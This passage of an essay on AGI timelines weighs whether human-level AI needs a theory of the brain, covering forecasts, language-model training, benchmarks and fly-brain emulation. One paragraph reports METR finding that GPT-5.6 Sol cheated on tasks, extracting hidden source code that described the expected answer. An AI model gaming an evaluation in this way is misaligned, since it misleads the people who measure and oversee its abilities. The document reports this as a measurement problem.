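- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** an AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a stricter standard than human-level AI.

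The group's dates have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model forecast the automated coder for May 2031, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI systems were completing longer programming tasks than he had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money it earns.

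On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the increase to AI itself.

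That puts a lot of weight on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters wrote the update quickly and warned of possible errors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now inferred. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several of those methods use information from the same company.

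The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, obtained a much later median date, 2050, for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from its panel of experts in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, gives the definition used as an AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

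Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger version of AGI. The weaker version is a system that passes a set of tests including a university entrance exam in mathematics and an old video game. The stronger one must also assemble a model car and pass for human in a two-hour conversation with expert judges. Users may base their predictions on any evidence they like. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that the forecasts for both versions had moved from about 50 years away to roughly 2030, about five years from 2025.

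The same review shows how much forecasts can depend on definitions. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time businesses need to adopt new technology. However, in both questions respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not what anyone would adopt. Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from the wording.

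A forecast is even worse when it comes without a definition of AGI. Lee pointed out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report* of October 2026 with "AGI 2027" and did not say what would count as AGI.

Recent experience somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, had underestimated it even more. Only the heads of AI companies had generally been too optimistic. This suggests that the panel's date may be too late, although a long delay could still follow 18 months of fast progress.

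### Whether any long forecast depends on neuroscience

None of these forecasts bases a late date on the slow progress of brain science. Sarma and colleagues identify three main disagreements among forecasters, none of which need involve neuroscience: whether scaling up existing AI methods will be enough, how quickly the economy will adopt AI, and how much AI will speed up its own development.

The median forecast doesn't show the reasons behind individual forecasts, so some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may still have had the brain in mind. A forecaster might think, for example, that existing systems lack something that lets people learn from very few examples, and that engineers won't find it for decades. But that is mainly a claim about what AI systems can't do, and researchers can test it on those systems. To argue from neuroscience that human-level AI is decades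 away, as Allen and Greaves tried to do in 2011, a forecaster has to show that engineers need a theory of the brain to supply whatever is missing.

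## AI systems built without a theory of the brain (2022 to 2026)

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, large language models have become the most general AI systems ever built. This makes them the best available test of premise 1, the claim that building human-level AI requires knowing how the brain produces cognition. A single human-level system built without that knowledge would refute the premise.

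At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the tests on which Astra did best, said Astra's result did not prove that it was AGI. Without an undisputed example of AGI, the evidence has to come from how engineers make these systems and what the systems can do.

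### How engineers train a language model

Engineers begin with an enormous collection of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is an artificial neural network with billions of weights, set at random to start with. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program then scores the prediction:

loss = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit if p is 1/2 and about 10 bits if p is 1/1,000. Backpropagation uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

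Engineers then train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

No step in building these models uses a person's genome or a model of a living neuron. The training text includes articles about genetics and neuroscience, but the model learns from them in the same way as it learns from any other text. The engineers also have no theory of how the finished model thinks, and researchers are still trying to work that out. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* reprints a passage in which Allen and Greaves wrote that such software would need a "prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", but engineers have made considerable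 progress without it.

Language models still depend heavily on human thought, because people wrote most of the text used to train them. But nobody had to explain how the brain produces such text in order to build the models.

### What AI took from brain research

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) made a strong case for neuroscience's usefulness by tracing several of AI's main methods to research on brains and animals. The paper came from DeepMind, the AI company that the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis co-founded.

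One was the layered vision network. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in particular places. Other cells combine these responses over a wider area. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, have a similar structure, in which early layers detect edges and later ones detect shapes such as ears or faces.

Reward learning came from experiments on animals. If a dog learns that a bell predicts food, and then that a light predicts the bell, it will respond to the light even if food has never directly followed it. Temporal-difference learning explains this by updating each prediction from the next one, without waiting for the reward:

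new V(light) = V(light) + α × [reward + V(bell) − V(light)]

V is the reward the animal expects after a signal, and α sets how fast it learns. Suppose V(bell) is 1, V(light) is 0 and α is 0.1. When the bell follows the light, V(light) rises to 0.1, although no food has arrived. Programs that used this method learned to play backgammon and, later, Go at an expert level.

Other parts of modern AI were influenced less by the brain. Quanta Magazine reports that backpropagation was not directly based on neuroscience, and Stone notes in *AI versus the human brain* (2024) that researchers generally consider it an implausible way for living neurons to learn. Reinforcement learning for language models often leaves out temporal-difference updates and instead compares several attempts at the same problem.

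The origin of attention is harder to classify. This mechanism lets a model draw on the most relevant earlier words, and current language models use it in nearly every layer. Hassabis and colleagues linked it to how a primate's gaze moves from one object to another. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced the mechanism in machine translation in 2014, later recalled that he got the idea from translation exercises at school, when his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Anyone can observe this behaviour without studying a brain.

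The basic form of current language models, a network that learns by changing the strength of its connections, therefore comes from neuroscience. But artificial neurons only slightly resemble living ones. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

Hassabis and colleagues were interested in the top two of David Marr's three levels of analysis, the problem a system solves and the steps it follows, and considered the physical parts less relevant. They did not want a complete account of the brain either, and called biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". Much of the knowledge that premise 2 describes as missing, about genes and brain chemistry, concerns the physical parts.

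They had a good reason for wanting the guide. They thought that very few possible AI designs would reach human level, and the brain is the only proof that any design can. If so, ignoring neuroscience could add many years to engineers' search. This supports the view that brain research speeds up AI, a weaker claim than premise 1.

### The tightrope walker in 2026

In a 2011 essay, Allen and Greaves said that a medical program could not infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. Today's leading chatbots easily make this inference and can explain why an ear infection might make the walker fall. This example alone is a weak test, because the answer may have been in a model's training data, either from the essay, which is online, or from other writing about tightrope walkers. But chatbots also answer a vast range of everyday questions that nobody prepared them for, which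 no program could do in 2011.

A reader who discussed the essay in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* suspected that human-level AI would not be far off by the time a machine could make the tightrope inference. Chatbots have been able to make it for about four years, and people still disagree about how far off human-level AI is, so a task that seems to require general intelligence may not require it.

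Allen and Greaves also argued that AI was so brittle because researchers had built narrow experts and tried to combine them, whereas people acquire general knowledge of the world first and specialise later. This diagnosis has held up well. Models now gain broad knowledge by learning to predict the next token, and later training adds particular skills. But engineers found this better order without first learning how children acquire knowledge.

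AI systems are still brittle in some ways. In 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. One problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and several models subtracted the five from the total. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that such "unhumanlike failures" have persisted as the systems have progressed. A model may beat people at advanced mathematics and still get an elementary problem wrong, or answer a question correctly in one wording but not in another.

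### New games and longer tasks

ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, comes close to measuring the ability to cope with a different game, which Allen and Greaves's chess program lacked. It gives the player small, unfamiliar video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

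At the launch, the best AI systems scored about half a percent. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, reached 30 percent in July. In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, and it scored 62.7 percent with one and 99.9 percent with the other. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model the state of the game, passes on the model's moves, and affects how much of its earlier play the model can consult.

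The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is neutral between developers and therefore better for comparing models. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The higher score still has some meaning, because a person would also do worse at a long game without notes, but the 37-point gap shows that it measures the software as well as the model. ARC Prize also cautioned that its games are closed and predictable, unlike most of the world. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

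Allen and Greaves also expected a long wait because, in AI Impacts' summary, AI research did not appear to be improving exponentially. METR now has a measure of AI systems that does grow exponentially. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

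*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon for the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, was about a working week by November 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about three and a half times in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or once every 3.7 months. This is close to Faisal's figure of 3.6 months for the trend.

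A model with a horizon of a week fails half of the tasks of that length, so it does not work reliably for a week. The estimated horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

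Cheating also makes horizons difficult to estimate. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

Even so, no plausible correction would put these systems back at the level of 2011. Most of the improvement came from more computing power, more data and better training, while neuroscientists still could not explain how a worm's 302 neurons control its behaviour.

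### Judgement and open-ended research

Many intellectual jobs have no answer that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some of the tests depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

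In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, but human-level AI would have to be able to do this kind of research.

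In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that test results exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work because testers choose tasks with clear outcomes. He compares forecasts with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

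AI has sped up research despite its weak judgement. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. He adds that METR's full report found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version.

These failures would support premise 1 if engineers needed a theory of the brain to fix them, but nobody has shown that they do. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or slow to appear, but engineers can ask experienced people to judge a model's work, and may find better methods. However, good judgement may depend on something in the brain that engineers will not discover by trial and error.

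### Data, memory and physical skill

Children learn language from far less data than AI systems do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many. As Anthony Zador argued, some of the difference may come from evolution, which gives the child a brain already suited to learning. A trained language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples, so it needs most of its data during its initial training. But the gap would still matter a great deal in fields with little data.

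Another difference is that most language models' weights stay fixed after release. The models can keep notes and look things up, but they do not build skill over several months as a new employee does. Simply continuing to train a network can make it lose old abilities, because training on a new task changes weights that those abilities depend on.

Neuroscience has suggested a remedy. In the brain, some synapses become harder to change after learning. Hassabis and colleagues describe a method called elastic weight consolidation, which imitates this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

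total loss = loss on the new task + Σ kᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

For each weight, wᵢ* is the value it had after the old task, wᵢ is its current value, and kᵢ measures how much the old task depended on it. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights. The method reduces forgetting in small experiments, but it has not given language models anything like a person's ability to keep learning.

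Robots also remain much less reliable than an ordinary adult at jobs such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. Engineers have far fewer recordings of physical actions than pages of text. This gap matters less than the other two for human-level AI as defined here, which covers intellectual work. It would matter more if physical experience is necessary for some kinds of thinking.

### LeCun and the advocates of brain-like AI

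Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still maintained in September 2026 that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has almost none. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Current models often correct their own mistakes, and they complete programming tasks that take people days, which they could not do if the formula described them.

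LeCun's argument about experience is stronger. He estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and so has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun thinks children learn from this data how objects move and what their own actions will do, which people seldom write down. He wants machines to learn from video by predicting the outline of what will happen rather than every pixel.

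If LeCun is right, human-level AI may take longer than the trend in language models suggests. But his alternative is another engineered system that learns from data. It is loosely inspired by infants and does not depend on neuroscientists explaining them first, so he can be right about language models even if premise 1 is false.

Some neuroscientists want AI to follow the brain more closely. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who leads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does and that biological detail could help. His team reported in 2024 that networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. He also thinks that signals modelled on neuromodulators could help a network keep learning. But he expects engineers to need only some of the detail, because each addition requires more computing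 power, and he thinks an algorithm can replace the chemistry.

Stone wrote in December 2024 that predicting the next word could not provide the problem-solving that AGI requires. Later models' results in advanced mathematics count against this, although reinforcement learning has taken their training well beyond next-word prediction. He also pointed out that a chatbot is inactive between conversations, while a brain is always active. But engineers can keep a model running on a task for hours, and it's unclear what else constant activity would add.

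*Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) makes the more radical claim that devices will need a new kind of computing to replicate people. It argues that neurons do more than transistors, and that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside a computer's logic. The argument about theorems, like Nicolelis's appeal to Gödel, does not establish a barrier, because mathematicians prove such theorems by adopting stronger rules than the standard ones, and a computer can use those rules too. The argument about neurons is about copying people, whereas human-level AI only has to match what people can do.

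### Centaur and the difference between prediction and explanation

A language model's success does not show that it thinks as a person does. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues tried to build one, Centaur, that would at least behave like a person in psychology experiments. They collected more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments, including gambling games and memory tests. They wrote out each experiment as text, then trained a version of Llama to predict what each participant chose.

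Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. It gave the option a person chose a probability of about 64 percent (geometric mean), compared with about 57 percent for specialised psychological models. It also still predicted people's choices when an experiment changed, for example when a game it had learned with spaceships was retold with magic carpets. After the training, the model's internal activity matched recordings of human brain activity more closely than before, even though they had trained it only on choices.

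Critics replied that predicting behaviour is different from reproducing the process behind it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and would give a reaction time of one millisecond, which is impossible for a person. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for several tasks with an instruction to always give the same letter. On some tasks Centaur still predicted what people had done under the original instructions, so it was probably relying on patterns in their earlier choices.

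In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, Centaur is an imperfect simulation. It may still help psychologists find theories. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted but an existing theory did not, and used them to improve the theory. The critics' results count against treating Centaur as an explanation of the mind, but they have little bearing on whether AI can do a person's job, because software can do accounting, for example, without sharing the human tendency to forget the eighth digit of a number.

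Artificial networks may also come to partly resemble brains without anyone intending it. Ev Fedorenko, who studies language and the brain at MIT, and her team found that artificial networks and human brains process sentences in some similar ways. One possible reason is that the structure of language favours certain ways of processing it. If so, engineers may rediscover parts of human cognition before neuroscientists have explained them.

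### How far the comparison with aeroplanes holds

Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers were "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. People often make the same point by saying that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

The history of flight fits the evidence from AI quite well. Birds gave the Wright brothers at least one important idea. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards seemed to keep their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers built an aircraft whose wings could twist. But they did not need to know how a bird's muscles or nerves worked. They also did not have the modern theory of lift, which Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski developed between 1902 and 1906, around the time of the first powered flight in 1903. They relied instead on measurements from their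 wind tunnel.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, falls as its developers use more computation to train it. Each tenfold increase reduced the loss by about 11 percent. Engineers could use this trend to predict the benefit of a larger model without a theory of thought. But the trend only predicts loss, and nobody has an equally good way to estimate how much progress towards human-level AI a lower loss represents.

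The comparison with aeroplanes is weaker for the range of abilities. Aeroplanes are faster than any bird and carry far more, but they can't land on a twig, catch a fly or live on seeds. This doesn't matter to passengers, who only want to travel. Human-level AI, however, has to do nearly all the intellectual work a person can, which is more like requiring an aeroplane to do nearly everything a bird does in the air. Engineers who ignore the brain may find it much easier to surpass some of its abilities than to match all of them.

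Language models also depend on people far more than aeroplanes depend on birds, because they learn from trillions of words that people wrote. A model can therefore acquire human skills that nobody knows how to explain, provided that people leave enough evidence of them in writing. Scientists publish their results in great detail but seldom record why they dropped a bad idea after a week, so a model has much less evidence to learn from about when to abandon an idea.

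## Attempts to run whole brains on computers (2024 to 2026)

Copying a brain is attractive partly because the copy could contain skills and habits of judgement that nobody has written down. Since 2024, researchers have run one model of nearly every neuron in a fly's brain and another with as many neurons as a human brain. A company has also announced that it "uploaded" a fly, but none of these models is a faithful copy of a brain.

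### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three steps: recording the activity of neurons in a living animal, mapping the wiring of a dead animal's brain, and building a computer model from both sets of data. The wiring shows which neurons are connected, and the recordings show how they behave. Ideally, both come from the same animal, but such paired data are extremely rare.

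Recording neural activity is the furthest behind. Electrodes can now follow several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred in 2008. Calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when a neuron is active, can cover about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex or nearly the whole brain of a young zebrafish. But the glow changes too slowly to show every electrical pulse. Voltage imaging can show single pulses, but only in tens of thousands of neurons. Nobody has simultaneously recorded single pulses from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain.

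Even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* are hard to record. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the best recordings cover about half of them, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still. When it crawls, its head swings so fast that researchers can follow fewer than a third of the neurons. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second. The best optical methods manage about 20 million, or 860,000 times fewer.

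Mapping has advanced much faster. Biologists have completed the connectomes of several adult fruit flies. They have also scanned whole brains of young zebrafish and are correcting the software's tracing errors. Most of these maps still lack information about receptors and other molecules. Expansion microscopy may supply some of it. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, and the tissue swells to up to 20 times its original size. An ordinary light microscope can then show synapses, and dyes can mark particular proteins.

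The main obstacle to the third step, building the model, is a lack of data. A computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. But even a simple model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable values, and recordings often cannot determine them because different values can produce the same activity. Schons thinks an emulation would also need neuromodulators, some non-neuronal cells, and synapses that change with experience. Most models leave out neuromodulators, and no existing model includes all three.

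In mammals, wiring maps will probably be complete long before recordings of neural activity are. Researchers will then have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

### The 2008 roadmap

After holding a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom set out a plan for emulating a human brain in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They proposed that copying a brain requires little understanding of the whole. Researchers would need a list of its parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If certain rhythms are essential to thought, for example, a model with the right parts will produce them even if its makers don't know what they are for. They added that researchers would still need some understanding to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

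Their plan depends on what they called scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser beam will grow without following each atom, because the details average out, but they cannot do this with turbulence, where small eddies affect large ones. If the brain is more like turbulence, a model that leaves out the smallest details will give wrong results, and emulation may be infeasible.

In an informal poll, most participants in the workshop expected that one of three levels of detail would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy a computer fast enough to run a human brain at each level:

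| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, if prices follow supercomputers | Year, if prices follow ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also voltages and ion channels in each part of the neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also the amounts of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

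The roadmap concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if the second of these levels was enough. It predicted that the main limits would be computing power and money for large scanning facilities, and it saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. But nobody has yet faithfully emulated even the worm, although computers have been fast enough for decades. The roadmap underestimated how hard it would be to measure what neurons do.

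### Where the date of 2064 comes from

People often cite a 50 percent chance of human brain emulation by 2064. The figure comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, who assumed that emulation would arrive when the last of three requirements was met:

arrival = the latest of (fast enough computers, a scanned human brain, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model)

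He chose a range of possible dates for each requirement and had a computer draw from these ranges 100,000 times. Half of the successful runs produced an emulation before 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. In 2.4 percent, the emulation came before 2040.

The 50 percent figure assumes that emulation eventually arrives. In 20 percent of the runs, computers never became powerful enough. Counting these as failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 to 40 percent. With an older set of data on computer prices, the median was 2059, but 51 percent of the runs failed, so the chance by 2059 was about 25 percent. Sandberg warned against treating the failure rates as serious estimates of whether emulation is possible.

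The date is also weak evidence about how fast neuroscience will advance, because Sandberg had to guess that. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and that the neuroscience would eventually succeed, at a time he drew from a wide range of dates. He thought there was probably no better method, since nobody can tell which past projects this one resembles until much of the work is done. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, warned that most forecasts of emulation consider only some of the technologies it needs and so may miss the slowest one, and Sandberg's model may do the same.

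### A model of the fly's brain

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain in *Nature*. It had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, all taken from a connectome. Each model neuron worked like a leaky bucket that tips over when it is full. Its voltage v rose with input from other neurons, g, and otherwise drifted back to a resting value:

τ × (rate of change of v) = g − (v − resting voltage)

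Here τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When v reached a threshold, the neuron fired and its voltage was reset. Each neuron it connected to then received a change in g, which soon faded:

change in g = w × number of synapses × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory)

Software had estimated from the microscope images which neurotransmitter each neuron used, and this determined the sign of its connections. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the model's neurons differed only in their connections. They all had the same threshold and τ, and the whole brain used a single value of w, found by trial and error.

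Even so, the model made useful predictions. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-tasting neurons in the model, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The model predicted which neurons in between would respond and which could trigger feeding on their own. The team confirmed several of these predictions in living flies by activating neurons with light. The model also identified neurons involved in cleaning the antennae.

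Some descriptions of the model put its accuracy above 90 percent. This is the share of tested predictions that agreed with experiments, mostly on whether particular neurons are involved in feeding or grooming. It is not the share of a fly's behavior that the model reproduces. The figure also depends on which neurons researchers test. If only 10 neurons in 100 could trigger feeding, a model that predicted "no" for every neuron would be right 90 percent of the time. The model's success in identifying neurons that do trigger feeding is more impressive.

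Schons notes that most of the simulated brain was silent during these tests, and that the model did not fly, learn or court a mate. A wiring-based simulation of the worm had done much worse in 2023, when researchers compared it with recordings of signals between neurons. One likely reason is that the worm test was harder, because the simulation had to predict how strongly one neuron responded to another in thousands of pairs, while the fly tests mostly checked whether a neuron took part in a known behaviour.

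### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned itself and ate. Beside it, a cloud of glowing dots represented its brain activity. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one.

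Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which Randal Koene co-founded to promote emulation. It published a detailed reply, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body built by other researchers. The body already had routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on and steered. Eon's fly had no nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where thousands of neurons in a real fly turn such commands into steps.

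The glowing dots came from a separate model of the fly's visual system, and Eon called this activity "somewhat decorative" in its technical description. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The Carboncopies Foundation argued that even a random signal could have produced what looked like fly behaviour in such a body.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, made a similar point in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was better than a random network. Shiu largely agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

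Connecting a brain model to a body was reasonable engineering, but the company was wrong to present it as an upload. An upload would have to respond to new situations as the original fly would and, at least in principle, keep what that fly had learned.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington posted an experiment that made the same point with a deliberately absurd model, which combined the wiring of a worm with the body of a fly. They named it *The digital sphinx*, after the mythical creature with a human head and a lion's body.

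The worm part was a network of 302 model neurons with fixed connections. Brunton's team placed it between two trainable artificial networks. One fed it sensory signals from the virtual fly's body, and the other turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The team then trained the two artificial networks with reinforcement learning, rewarding movements that resembled those of a real walking fly. Although worms have no legs, the sphinx learned to walk convincingly.

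A walking fly is good evidence for a brain model only if a wrong model would be unlikely to produce one. Bayes' rule states this exactly:

odds that the model is faithful after the test = odds before × (chance of walking if faithful ÷ chance of walking if not)

Suppose a faithful model would walk 95 percent of the time after training. If an unfaithful model would do the same, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing the model walk doesn't change the odds that it is faithful. If an unfaithful model would walk only 5 percent of the time, those odds rise 19-fold. The sphinx suggests that the ratio is close to 1 for walking trained in this way. Shiu's successful predictions about particular feeding neurons are better evidence, because a model with the wrong wiring would be unlikely to identify the right neurons.

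The experiment's three reviewers at the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but wanted stronger support for it. Brunton's team had suggested that a random network would work as well as the worm's, because the learning happens elsewhere, but they had not tried one. A reviewer asked them to test a random network and a shuffled version of the worm's wiring, which they would need to do to tell whether the worm's connections helped.

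The worm's wiring may have helped. Two reviewers pointed out that a crawling worm also moves rhythmically, so training may have found a real rhythm in the wiring and passed it to the fly's legs. The model would then still be a bad copy of a fly, but its success would not be meaningless. One reviewer suspected that the worm's wiring would do worse at a task such as navigating by sight, and asked how the team would have recognised a useless model if they had used a fly's brain and not known in advance that the model was wrong.

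One answer, which the Carboncopies Foundation recommends, is to compare a model's internal activity with a living brain's, both during a task and at rest. For example, a fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. A faithful model should show the same pattern without being trained to produce it. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests in which researchers disturb particular neurons and check whether the model responds as the animal does. They note that the field has no agreed standard for such tests.

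### The male fly connectome

Eon's fly lacked a nerve cord partly because the connectome that Shiu used covered only the brain. With help from Google, the Janelia Research Campus produced a newer map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which includes the brain and nerve cord and has about 166,700 neurons. In September 2026 its release led to many videos in which the fly's wiring appeared to play *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

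Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about AI, looked for the code behind these videos. Most of the demonstrations he could check did not use the connectome to turn what the fly senses into what it does. The maker of the *Beat Saber* demonstration said it had been trained heavily on one song and could not play others, so it was hardly using the visual input. Some programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, and others had adjusted the strengths of the connectome's connections until it performed the task. Mineault wrote that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point".

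He thinks the nerve cord could be a "game changer", because researchers can now follow a signal from the brain to the neurons that move the legs. They still have to estimate how strong each synapse is, how long signals take to cross it and how each neuron responds to its inputs.

Success with flies may also be weak evidence that the same approach would work for people. Flies' brains are much alike, and much of their behaviour comes from wiring they are born with. The mammalian cortex depends more on learning, so two people's connections may differ in important ways, and a model with fixed synapses would miss more of what the brain does than it would for a fly.

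### What a human connectome would cost

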